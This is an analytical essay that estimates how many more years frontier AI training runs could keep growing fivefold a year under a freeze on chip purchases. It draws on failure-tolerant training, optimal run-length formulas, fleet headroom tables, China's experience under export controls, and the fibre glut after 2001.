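The more chips a run uses, the more often failures interrupt it. Douillard and colleagues simulated this, assuming one interruption per chip per year. With 150,000 chips, conventional training did useful work 72% of the time, or 88% if the software could continue on the remaining chips after a failure. With 1.2 million chips, these figures fell to 27% and 58%. Decoupled DiLoCo, with the chips split into eight groups, did useful work 98% of the time with 150,000 chips and 88% with 1.2 million.

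The simulation assumes a high failure rate. Meta's log from Llama 3.1 405B implies about one unexpected interruption per GPU every six years. At that rate, 870,000 H100s would cause about as many interruptions as the 150,000 simulated chips. With good conventional software, a 5% run should therefore lose about an eighth of its time to failures alone.

The looser method also lets a developer borrow chips for part of a run. Douillard and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model while repeatedly adding and removing groups of chips, to imitate a daily cycle in which some chips become free at night. When the number of chips doubled for half of the work, Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 75% of the original time without a loss of quality. Conventional training got no faster because of the time needed to add the chips and exchange gradients with them. During a freeze, a developer could use this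 method to train at night on chips that serve customers during the day, so that training and serving users would compete less for chips.

### Combining chip generations

A run at several sites may also have to combine chips of different ages, which leaves the faster ones idle when every chip must finish each step together. An H100 is about three times as fast as an A100, so if both received the same amount of data, the H100 would be idle for about two-thirds of every step. Developers can give the A100 a third as much data, but they also have to allow for differences in memory and connections, and some imbalance usually remains.

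Colossus is a mild example of mixing chip types. Pilz and colleagues believe that in March 2025 it contained about 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, which differ mainly in memory. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* includes a harder test, with four groups on one type of Google TPU and four on another. The slowest group was 18% slower than the fastest before the experimenters added another 10% of variation.

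When every group had to wait for the slowest, the system did useful work 84% of the time. When the central program combined updates as soon as any group was ready, this rose to 100%, but the model's average score fell from 54.4 to 51.4 on text benchmarks and from 37.6 to 25.7 on image benchmarks. Waiting briefly for more groups kept useful work at 100% and brought the scores back to 55.3 and 37.0. The model had only 2 billion parameters, and an 18% gap is far smaller than the gap between an A100 and an H100. The paper also names the chips inconsistently, and only one of the two pairs it mentions spans two generations.

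A run on 5% of the fleet would not need to mix chip types. Blackwell chips supply about half of the world's peak AI arithmetic, so the run would need about a tenth of them. Mixing matters more to a company like Anthropic, which uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Each maker's chips need different software, so Anthropic would find it harder to put most of its capacity into one synchronised run.

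### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's skills in areas such as mathematics and programming. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the training software updates the model to favor the better ones. Only the last step needs tightly connected chips. A machine that generates attempts needs a copy of the model and a supply of problems, and it sends back mostly text. A trillion tokens of text take up about 4 terabytes, while a single exchange of gradients for Epoch AI's 16-trillion-parameter model would involve about 32 terabytes.

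The generating machines need fresh copies of the model from time to time. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about one terabyte in 8-bit numbers, which a 5-gigabit-per-second connection can deliver in less than half an hour. Attempts made with a slightly outdated copy are usually still useful. Older chips can also generate attempts, since the rest of the run doesn't have to wait for them at each step.

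Generation can occupy many of the chips. By the usual rule of thumb, generating a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, so generation accounts for at least a quarter of the operations. Its share of the chips is larger, because chips usually have lower utilisation when they produce text one token at a time. If utilisation were 10% for generation and 40% for training, generation would need 57% of the chips. A developer with 870,000 H100e would then need tight connections between only about 370,000 of them.

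Developers say little about the hardware they use for reinforcement learning. Lockwood infers from circumstantial evidence that OpenAI trained its first reasoning model on a smaller and older cluster than the one it used for its largest model of that period: the two models were released close together, and Microsoft had mentioned only one new giant machine. The benefit also depends on whether developers can make good use of much more reinforcement learning, which OpenAI reportedly could not yet do when it trained GPT-5.

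### The best length for a run

Training runs for frontier language models have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Llama 3.1 405B took 72 days to train, and outsiders believe GPT-4 took about 100. Runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because a developer that starts a very long one commits itself to methods that competitors will soon improve on.

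Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a formula. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants the best possible model by a deadline *T*. If it starts at time *S*, it can train for *T* − *S* with the chips and algorithms available at *S*. If these improve at a continuous rate *g*, the effective compute of the run, meaning its operations adjusted for the quality of its algorithms, is proportional to

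*e^(gS) × (T − S)*

Waiting another week makes the first factor larger and the second smaller. The first grows at the rate *g*, and the second shrinks at the rate 1/(*T* − *S*). The best starting time is when the two rates are equal, which gives

*best length = T − S = 1/g*

Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 3 a year, and that chip performance per dollar improves by a factor of 1.35 a year. The combined factor is 4.05, and its natural logarithm, 1.40, is *g*. The best length for a run is therefore 1/*g*, which is 0.71 years or 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If training time continued on its past trend, it would reach 8.6 months around May 2027.

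The original article allowed runs of up to 14 or 15 months because it relied on an older, slower estimate of algorithmic progress. When it also assumed that budgets would grow and that developers couldn't add chips during a run, the best length fell to 6.5 months, because developers had another reason to wait before starting: they would have more money later.

If purchases stopped, better algorithms would be the only reason to delay a training run, because developers would not be getting better chips or larger budgets. With algorithmic progress of 3x a year, the best length for a run would be 10.9 months. If spending stayed flat, developers could still buy improved chips each year, so the best length would still be 8.6 months.

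The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates, ranging from about 2.8× to 4× a year. Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so progress could slow if the compute for experiments stopped growing. The table applies the formula to a wider range of rates.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Best length if chips improve 1.35 times a year | Best length if developers can't buy new chips |
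|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 5.7 months | 6.7 months |
| 4 times | 7.1 months | 8.7 months |
| 3 times | 8.6 months | 10.9 months |
| 2 times | 12.1 months | 17.3 months |
| 1.5 times | 17.0 months | 29.6 months |

If a freeze on chip purchases also slowed algorithmic progress from 3x to 2x a year, the best length for a training run would double from 8.6 to about 17 months. Epoch AI likewise says that runs could last more than a year if developers expected progress or investment to slow.

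Lengthening a run improves the model less than the added operations alone would. On the same chips, a 10.9-month run performs 3.6 times as many operations as a three-month run. But if both finish on the same day, the longer run started almost eight months earlier, with algorithms about half as efficient, so its effective compute is only 1.8 times as large. A six-month run achieves 86% of the maximum effective compute, so a developer would lose little by choosing a run much shorter than 10.9 months.

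### Changing a run midway

The formula assumes that a run keeps the chips and algorithms it started with. This is probably too strict for chips, since Epoch AI believes that developers can add new ones during a run with some engineering effort. If so, a developer that stopped buying chips could start a run at once and add the last ones it had ordered as they arrived.

In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case to their article in which developers can add chips during a training run but have to choose their algorithms at the start. With the article's original growth rates, this raises the best run length from 6.5 to 10.2 months.

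Developers can also apply some improvements in algorithms to a run in progress. They regularly save the model's state in case of a crash, and a reader of *The longest training run* pointed out on the forum LessWrong that they can resume from a saved state with a better learning method. They can also change the training data or install faster software. The number of parameters and the basic design are much harder to change.

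The formula can allow for this. Let *a* be the rate of progress from improvements that a run can adopt midway and *f* the rate from those that it has to include from the start. The best length is then

*ln(1 + a/f) ÷ a*

If algorithms improve threefold each year and chips don't improve, the best length for a training run is 10.9 months when the run can't use any of the algorithmic progress made after it starts. The best length rises to about 15 months if the run can use half of that progress, and about 20 months if it can use three-quarters. Nobody has publicly measured the true fraction, but it is surely above zero, so the point at which a run becomes too long is probably later than 10.9 months.

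A developer can also keep training a model after releasing it. It might train a model for six months, release it, then train it for another six. The second release would have had a year of training, but customers would have waited only six months for each release, and the developer wouldn't have to repeat the first six months of training.

The drawback is that the model keeps its original size. A common rule from the research behind DeepMind's Chinchilla model is that about 20 tokens of training data per parameter produces the best model for a given amount of computation. To use four times as much computation, a developer would ideally double both the parameters and the data. If it continues training the old model instead, it needs four times the data, or 80 tokens per parameter, and the later tokens improve the model less.

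Developers already accept some of this inefficiency because smaller models are cheaper to run for customers. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was trained on about 39 tokens per parameter. Continued training would therefore probably work well for one or two extensions, but after that a developer would do better to start a larger model.

### What developers do in practice

There is little sign that developers have used the formula to plan their runs. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* examined 95 past runs and found that their GPUs were 2.5 years old on average and delivered about half the performance per dollar available at the time. Developers who timed their runs to get the best hardware would be unlikely to use GPUs that old. The longest run, from 2019, lasted six months, which is slightly longer than the strictest version of the formula allowed but well within the limits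 of the other versions.

This criticism matters less if chip purchases stop, because better hardware is then no longer part of the calculation. Competition could still shorten runs, however. In a comment on the article, a member of Epoch AI says that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing later. He still expects runs to last at most about a year while progress stays fast. Rivals could keep releasing better products during a freeze on chips, so many developers would probably end their runs before reaching the formula's optimal length.

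Lockwood sees a trend towards shorter runs. He looked at a couple of dozen production runs and found that customers preferred to train medium-sized models for hours or days. Long runs need specialists on call around the clock, and a model can become unstable after weeks of expensive training. If a month's work on 10,000 GPUs takes only three days on 100,000, a developer also finds out sooner whether its design works. His sample is weak evidence about the very largest models, and in a freeze the extra 90,000 GPUs would be hard to get. To train a larger model, developers short of chips would have to run for more months and accept the added risk.

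The longer frontier runs already take, the less developers can gain by extending them, but companies rarely disclose how long their runs last. Epoch AI has projected that typical frontier runs will reach about nine months in 2027 or a full year in 2029, depending on the method. If run lengths grow 1.4 times a year, these projections imply runs of four to five months at the end of 2025. Extending those runs to 10.9 months would multiply the number of operations by 2 to 2.7, compared with 3.6 for a developer that still trained for three months.

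## How many years of larger runs the fleet could supply

If purchases had stopped at the end of 2025, the chips already installed or on order could probably have kept training runs growing fivefold a year for about 1.3 more years. Plausible assumptions give a range of three months to two and a half years. If spending had stayed flat instead of stopping, the middle estimate would be only about three months longer.

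As before, the years gained are the logarithm of the headroom divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth of runs.

The largest part of the headroom comes from giving a single run more of the fleet. A run the size of Grok 4 would have taken about 1% of the fleet at the end of 2025. If a developer could raise that share to 10%, runs could grow tenfold, which would take 1.4 years at the historical pace of fivefold growth a year. A ceiling of 40%, the top of Epoch AI's 2024 range for one developer's share of chips, would allow 2.3 years of growth. The higher ceiling adds only about ten months because runs growing at that pace quadruple in that time.

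No commercial developer has an obvious way to reach 40%, and 5% is a more realistic limit. The table starts from that limit and adds the other parts, assuming purchases stop at the end of 2025.

| Change during the freeze | Factor | Years gained |
|---|---|---|
| Run share rises from 1% to 5% | 5 | 1.00 |
| Run length rises from 3 to 6 months | 2 | 0.43 |
| Chips on order arrive, taking the fleet from 16 to 26.7 million H100e | 1.67 | 0.32 |
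| 6% of chips fail each year | 0.91 | −0.06 |
| Total | 15.2 | 1.69 |

Chip failures shorten the time the fleet could supply larger runs by about three weeks. Losing a quarter of the chips would shorten it by only about two months, and losing half would shorten it by five. These estimates hold utilisation at 40% throughout. Raising it to 50% would add less than two months, and more frequent interruptions in larger runs would offset some of that gain.

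### Low, middle and high cases

The fleet changes while runs grow, so the growth ends when a run that gets five times larger every year meets the limit set by the fleet at that moment. After *t* years, this happens when

*5^t = share factor × length factor × (fleet at time t ÷ fleet at the freeze)*

The cases below use these assumptions:

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest run share | 5% | 5% | 10% |
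| Longest run after a purchase stop | 3 months | 6 months | 10.9 months |
| Longest run under flat spending | 3 months | 6 months | 8.6 months |
| Suppliers fill existing orders after a purchase stop | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chips that fail each year | 9% | 6% | 3% |
| Yearly gain in performance per dollar under flat spending | None | 20% | 49% |

In the low case, a government ban might void existing orders, and competition keeps developers from training longer than they do now. In the high case, one developer gets twice the realistic share of the fleet and trains for the optimal time under the economic formula.

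Every case starts with 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 and a largest training run that lasts 90 days. Under flat spending, buyers spend the same amount each year as in 2025, when they bought 13.3 million H100e.

The results depend heavily on how large the biggest run already was:

| Years of further fivefold growth | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase stop, run share starts at 1% | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
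| Purchase stop, run share starts at 2% | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Purchase stop, run share starts at 4% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Flat spending, run share starts at 1% | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Flat spending, run share starts at 2% | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Flat spending, run share starts at 4% | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

The 2% rows are probably the best guide. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and another half-year of growth at the historical pace would have brought the largest run to about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, which is what 2% of the fleet could supply in 90 days. The 1% rows apply if nobody had trained anything larger than Grok 4 by the end of the year, and the 4% rows if a developer had completed a run four times its size without announcing it.

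If the starting run is larger, growth ends sooner but at the same run size. After chip purchases stop, the middle case ends at about 8 × 10^27 FLOP in all three rows, roughly sixteen times Grok 4's training compute.

In most rows, flat spending extends growth only slightly, though it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Most of the chips that matter in the first year are already on order when the freeze begins, and fivefold growth uses up the spare capacity before later purchases add much. In the low case with a 4% start, growth ends after about three months with or without new orders.

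Basing flat spending on the latest quarter instead of the whole year makes little difference. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's shipments in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100e, or 65.5% of the total for the five largest makers. Together, the five therefore shipped about 4.5 million H100e that quarter, an annual rate of 18 million. Using 18 million instead of 13.3 million adds just under two months to the middle case.

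The growth rate matters somewhat more. With a 2% start, if purchases stop, the middle estimate of 1.3 years becomes 1.5 years at fourfold growth and 1.2 years at sixfold, the two ends of Epoch AI's interval. The calculation also uses the fleet's size on the day a run ends, although the fleet was smaller when the run began. Correcting this would shorten the flat-spending estimates by a month or two at most, and the others usually by less.

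### Whether there is enough data for such a run

Larger training runs need more data as well as more chips, and text could run short before computing power does. In *Slowdown After 2028*, an article on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov (2025) estimates that a sparse model using one in 32 of its parameters for each token might train best on about 240 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP would need 400 trillion tokens.

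The amount of data a run needs grows with the square root of its computation, so the middle case's final run would need about 550 trillion tokens. The largest training sets disclosed when Nesov wrote held 36 to 40 trillion tokens, so a set of that size would have to be repeated about 14 times. He cites experiments in which repeating data up to about five times did almost no harm and up to 15 repetitions were still somewhat useful. The middle case is therefore just within the useful range, but the high case, at nearly 3 × 10^28 FLOP, would need about 26 repetitions.

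Developers could get around this by building a less sparse model, which needs fewer tokens, or by spending more of the run on reinforcement learning, in which the model produces much of its own training data. Both would use the chips, though perhaps with less improvement per operation than in past runs.

### How this compares with Epoch AI's estimate

Second and Ho (2025), in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, reached a similar figure by a different method. They thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another one to two years, because developers could give training a larger share of the computing they had. Their main argument, though, is that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing adds about a year to the time needed to build it. On past trends a developer would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would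 push that back to about 2035.

They published no calculation for this, but their other numbers allow a rough estimate. They put the growth of OpenAI's computing, measured in dollars, at about 2.2 times a year. If training runs grew fivefold a year, the largest run's share of the company's capacity would have to be 2.3 times as large after one year and 5.2 times as large after two. If OpenAI had put its entire 2024 budget for final runs into one three-month run, that run would have used 29% of the company's capacity. From that starting point, the largest run would need half the capacity after eight months and all of it after a year and a half.

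This route still depends on growing investment. If OpenAI's capacity had stopped growing, the same run's share of it would have risen from 29% to 50% in four months. The middle estimate for a purchase stop reaches 1.3 years only because it adds longer runs and late deliveries, which Second and Ho did not mention in this connection. Its agreement with the one-to-two-year estimate is therefore partly a coincidence, and that estimate is not independent evidence about a freeze.

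Epoch AI published the estimate in September 2025, so the shorter end of the window has already passed. Spending rose throughout the following year, so we can learn little from that year about how long runs could have kept growing without the increase.

### Why a later freeze leaves less room

If recent trends continue, a later freeze would leave developers more chips but less headroom for larger runs. Headroom is the ratio of the largest possible run to the largest existing one, and existing runs have been growing faster than the fleet. The world's fleet grew 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026. If it keeps growing at that rate while runs grow fivefold a year, headroom shrinks by a factor of 1.9 a year. Each year of delay would therefore shorten the period of growth after the freeze by about five months.

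Under the middle assumptions and a starting share of 2% at the end of 2025, stopping purchases at that point would have left 1.3 years of fivefold annual growth in training runs. Stopping at the end of 2026 would leave about 0.9 years, and at the end of 2027 about 0.4. Stopping at the end of 2028 would leave none, because runs would already have reached the ceiling while purchases were still growing.

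If spending froze at the end of 2026, the final run could use about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, compared with 8 × 10^27 if it froze a year earlier. But developers would already be closer to that limit when the later freeze began.

Developers can also make runs larger by training for longer, but if they keep lengthening runs during the boom, they will have used up most of that gain before a freeze in 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI found that frontier training compute grew 4.8 times a year, while the compute possible in a one-year run grew 3.2 times. The two trends meet around March 2029, with a 90% interval from February 2028 to November 2030, and frontier runs would then last a year. Projecting the trends back to the end of 2025 makes a one-year run about 3.7 times as large as a frontier run, which would have lasted a little over three months.

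While chips are still on sale, however, a leading developer can offset much of the loss by growing faster than the fleet. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. If a developer's capacity quadruples every year and one run can always take half of it, the maximum share of the fleet available to one run also rises. Headroom then shrinks by a factor of only 1.25 a year, and a purchase stop at the end of 2026 would still leave about 1.1 years of larger runs.

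Developers could not outgrow the world's total computing for long. Josh You of Epoch AI gives the example of two developers that grow a third faster than the total, so that their combined share rises from 20% to about 80% in five years. Josh You notes that developers would reach the limit sooner if computing is spread over four or five of them. The five largest used about 38% of the running fleet at the end of 2025 and would reach 100% in about 3.4 years at the same relative pace. After that, a developer could keep quadrupling its computing only if the world's investment in AI infrastructure more than doubled every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Josh You thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

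His five-year figure and the 1.3-year estimate measure different things, so they don't conflict. In his scenario, developers increase their share of the world's chips about fourfold over five years. Training runs that grow fivefold a year would use up that increase in ten months.

All of these dates assume that runs followed their historical trend through 2026, which public evidence can't confirm. If Grok 4 is still the largest run, a run of that size would have taken only about 0.7% of the fleet in mid-2026, and the headroom has grown since the end of 2025. But the hardware for a much larger run exists. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has reached 1.5 million H100e, enough for a 90-day run of nearly 5 × 10^27 FLOP at one site. That run would probably take about 5% of the fleet, so a developer that has already used the whole site to train one model has little headroom left.

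### Growth after the headroom is spent

Once a developer can't take a larger share of the fleet or train for longer, its runs can grow only as fast as the fleet does. Under flat spending, that means a sharp slowdown. In the middle case, the running fleet grows by a factor of about 1.4 in the third year of the freeze, net of failed chips, and more slowly each year after that.

Nesov arrives at the same number by comparing individual training systems. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100s, with a combined speed of 7.2 × 10^18 operations a second. The site that OpenAI's partners were building in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, with a combined speed of about 1.1 × 10^21 operations a second. Nesov counts this as a 160-fold increase in four years, or 3.55 times a year. His figure is lower than Epoch AI's fivefold growth because it leaves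 out training time. Epoch AI estimates that runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and 3.55 × 1.4 is almost exactly 5.

Most of that growth in speed came from larger budgets. Nesov estimates that a system with 100,000 H100s cost $4 billion to $5 billion in full in 2024, and that Abilene costs $22 billion to $28 billion. If costs kept rising at this pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considers borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become far more capable. When budgets stop rising, speed grows only as fast as computing per dollar, by a factor of 1.4 a year instead of 3.55. At the earlier pace, training systems would become about 2,000 times as fast between 2022 and 2028. At the slower pace, another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

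If performance per dollar improved 1.49 times a year, Epoch AI's more recent figure, the second factor of 2,000 would take 19 years instead of 22. The world's fleet would grow faster than either rate at the start of a freeze, because it keeps its older chips, while Nesov's developer replaces one system with another of the same price. At 1.49 times a year, the total computing power ever sold would roughly double in the first year of flat spending and grow 1.7 times in the second. Annual growth would approach 1.49 times only after many years, as the chips bought before the freeze became a small part of the total.

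Readers of the article disagreed about whether 1.4 times a year was too low or too high. One multiplied growth in chip production by growth in chip efficiency and got 1.56 times a year. Nesov agreed this was reasonable for 2028 to 2045 if investment grew 10% a year, though he expected a slump before the recovery. Another reader thought performance per dollar could almost stop improving, because chip designers pay for research out of sales. Nesov replied that he was using the long historical trend as a starting point and was not confident it would continue.

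A one-time drop in prices could also let frozen budgets buy more computing. Nvidia earns a large margin on every chip, and it might have to give up some of it if its customers stopped increasing their spending. Nesov calculated that removing avoidable margins would cut the cost of a training system by at most 60%, so the same budget would buy up to 2.5 times as much computing. According to a later comment in the discussion, Nvidia's margin is only about a quarter of a data centre's cost, which would limit the gain to a factor of 1.3.

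Better and cheaper chips help only those who buy them, so a purchase stop rules out all of these gains, including the factor of 1.4. After the last deliveries, the fleet shrinks by perhaps 3% to 9% a year, and so does the largest run a developer can fit on its share. In the middle case with a 2% start, runs would peak at about 8 × 10^27 FLOP in the spring of 2027. Three years later, the same share of the fleet and the same six months of training would produce a run about 17% smaller.

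## What happened when purchases were restricted or collapsed

The estimate of 1.3 years had to be calculated because the world has never stopped buying AI chips. Two episodes resemble parts of a freeze. The United States has restricted China's access to the best chips since October 2022, and after the telecom industry crashed in 2001, internet companies relied for years on optical fibre laid during the boom.

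### What Chinese developers could buy

US rules cut off one chip after another, and Nvidia kept designing weaker ones to comply with them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a newsletter's attempt to count every chip available to Chinese companies, gives these estimates of legal purchases:

| Period | Nvidia chips on legal sale | Number bought | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
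| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 and H800 | 237,500 | 155,000 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 1.5 million | 224,000 |

The A800 and H800 were about as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower connections to other chips. The H20 had about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the best chips available at the time, though its fast memory made it good at running models for users.

Legal sales then almost stopped. The US government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, but China then restricted imports itself, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). In 2026 Nvidia got US licences to sell the faster H200. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had orders but had not shipped any, because the US required buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing had told companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad.

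Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure excludes smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 H100e for smuggled chips would raise the share to between 8% and 9%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a later count, based on customs records, which puts about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 in China.

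China's stock of AI chips grew even as its share of the world's stock fell. Smugglers brought in about 480,000 H100e in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and Huawei sold roughly half a million. Together that is about half of the 2 million H100e that China probably had at the end of the year, so its stock roughly doubled in 2025. Under flat spending, the mildest kind of freeze, the world's stock would grow by a factor of only 1.67 in the first year. Export controls have therefore slowed China's growth less than a freeze would slow the world's, at least when measured by the rated speed of the chips.

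### How large Chinese training runs have been

The clearest example of old chips remaining useful after a ban is the training of DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The company used H800s, which Nvidia had lost the right to sell in China fourteen months before the release. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the training took 2.79 million chip-hours on 2,048 of these chips. At 40% utilisation, that is about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

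*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that DeepSeek-V3 matched or outperformed Meta's Llama 3.1, and argues that better algorithms could keep improving AI if computing power suddenly stopped growing. The comparison shows that a developer short of chips can close much of the gap, but it is weaker evidence of how fast progress would continue. Llama 3.1 used all of its parameters for every token, which takes a lot of computation. DeepSeek reduced that computation by choosing a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, but a developer can make that switch only once. DeepSeek's 2.79 million GPU-hours also exclude the experiments that led to the design.

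DeepSeek's next large model still used little training compute by American standards. The company's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), says that the larger version uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, that training took about 1 × 10^25 FLOP, not counting the reinforcement learning that followed. That is half the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released three years earlier, and about a fiftieth of what Grok 4 took.

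In July 2026, Moonshot, a startup in Beijing, released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek-V4. Training it took about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP if it uses the same fraction of its parameters for each token as DeepSeek-V4 and was trained on the same amount of data, but both assumptions are guesses.

The gap in results is much smaller than the gap in computation. DeepSeek estimates that its model trails the best ones by three to six months on reasoning tests. IEEE ComSoc's *China's open source AI models to capture a larger share* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models lag by seven months on average. The lag shrank briefly in early 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and then widened again. According to The Information, Kimi K3 topped a coding leaderboard run by the company Arena, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's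 Claude Fable 5. A single leaderboard is a narrow test, but Fortune (2026) also reports that American startups and large companies have begun using Chinese models to cut their AI bills.

### Room for larger runs that nobody used

DeepSeek-V4's text training would have occupied about 3,100 H100e for 90 days, less than 0.2% of the chips in China. A run on 5% of China's chips, which seems a realistic share for the world's largest developers, would be about 30 times as large. By the headroom formula, that is enough for two years of fivefold annual growth without new chips. Yet DeepSeek's runs only about doubled each year between its third and fourth models.

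A shortage of chips evidently doesn't make a country or an industry pool the ones it has, which is a reason for caution about the middle estimate's assumption that some developer could gather 5% of the fleet. There are other explanations, though. ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent may have trained something larger without publishing its size, and DeepSeek may have found that experiments or serving customers were a better use of its chips.

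The headroom is also smaller than the total suggests, because many of China's chips are poorly suited to large training runs. Epoch AI concludes from a study of job advertisements that Chinese laboratories often run finished models on domestic chips but rarely use those chips for the main training of large models. IEEE ComSoc describes reports that DeepSeek tried chips from Huawei and other local makers for its new model, found them too slow, and turned to Nvidia's for at least part of the run. Cunningham notes in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that Reuters reported the use of Huawei's chips in some of the training, but Huawei's announcement did not specify a stage.

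If domestic chips worked as rated, China would already have a site that could train a much larger model. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with Huawei chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, they could perform 2.5 × 10^26 operations, half as many as Grok 4's training run used.

### How much the old chips explain

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use 2.8 million H100e in total, counting chips they rent in other countries.

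| Source of computing power | Millions of H100e | 90% interval | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.46 | 0.40–0.57 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 | 0.19–1.35 | 16% |
| Domestic chips | 0.90 | 0.56–1.10 | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 | 0.60–1.80 | 36% |

The chips bought before the October 2023 rules, which include every A100, A800 and H800 legally sold in China, come to about 218,000 H100e, or 8% of the total. The stock that existed when the serious restrictions began can therefore account for DeepSeek-V3, but for little of the computing power Chinese developers had by 2026.

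Smuggling is more important for training than its 16% share would imply, because smugglers mostly carry the best chips. Excluding the H20 and chips rented abroad, smuggled chips make up between two-thirds and three-quarters of the Nvidia computing power in China, depending on whether one uses ChinaTalk's estimate or Epoch AI's. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025), which also counts Huawei's chips, estimated that smuggled chips made up 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%. Smuggled chips are harder to keep running because Nvidia won't service them, and it is unclear whether other engineers can repair them well enough for large clusters. Operators everywhere would face a similar repair problem if replacement chips became unavailable.

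Rented chips are the least certain part of the count. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could only narrow the number to between 670,000 and 9 million H100e, because cloud companies don't publish it. Signal delay between China and foreign data centres seems to matter little for large training runs, because a developer in Beijing can run the whole job inside one cluster in Malaysia. ChinaTalk cites that delay in doubting that rented chips are useful for such runs, but, as a reader of the article pointed out, Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

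That route may be closing. *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an overview by the investment firm Wing VC, says that since 31 May 2026 any buyer with a Chinese parent company has needed a US licence to buy chips, wherever the buyer is based. The rule covers new purchases, so chips already installed in Southeast Asia can keep working. If smuggling also declines, Chinese developers may soon be closer to a real halt in purchases than they have been so far. Domestic production would replace only a little of the lost supply. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei is limited mainly by a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable memory that year.

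Chinese developers can also learn from rivals that still have plenty of chips. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, which saves much of the trial and error that went into the stronger model. Nobody outside the companies knows how much this has contributed. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that Kimi K3 challenges the idea that Chinese models advance simply by copying American ones. But the lag must be short partly because Chinese developers can use methods and results that others paid to discover. In a worldwide freeze, trailing developers could still catch up this way, but the leaders would have no one to learn from.

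Differences in revenue also complicate the comparison. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI, and would probably have bought fewer chips than American companies even without controls. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that his company's problem was chip bans, not money. That is plausible for DeepSeek, but not necessarily for startups that depend on sales.

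The Chinese case supports only the claim that, more than a year after sales have ended, a developer can still train a competitive model on chips it already owns. It is not evidence of how long the world's largest runs would keep growing, because Chinese runs were never close to that size and the supply of chips never stopped.

### The fibre left over from 2001

In the late 1990s telecom companies laid cable for internet traffic that they believed was growing tenfold a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko noticed at the time that traffic was only doubling each year. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* quotes him saying that the investments "were bound to blow up". Several cable companies went bankrupt, and the survivors lost 90% or more of their peak market value.

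The supply of long-distance fibre capacity in the United States far outgrew demand between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Odlyzko calculates in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* that the length of fibre grew fivefold. Better equipment multiplied the amount of data each fibre could carry by 100. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while traffic, which doubled every year, grew 16-fold.

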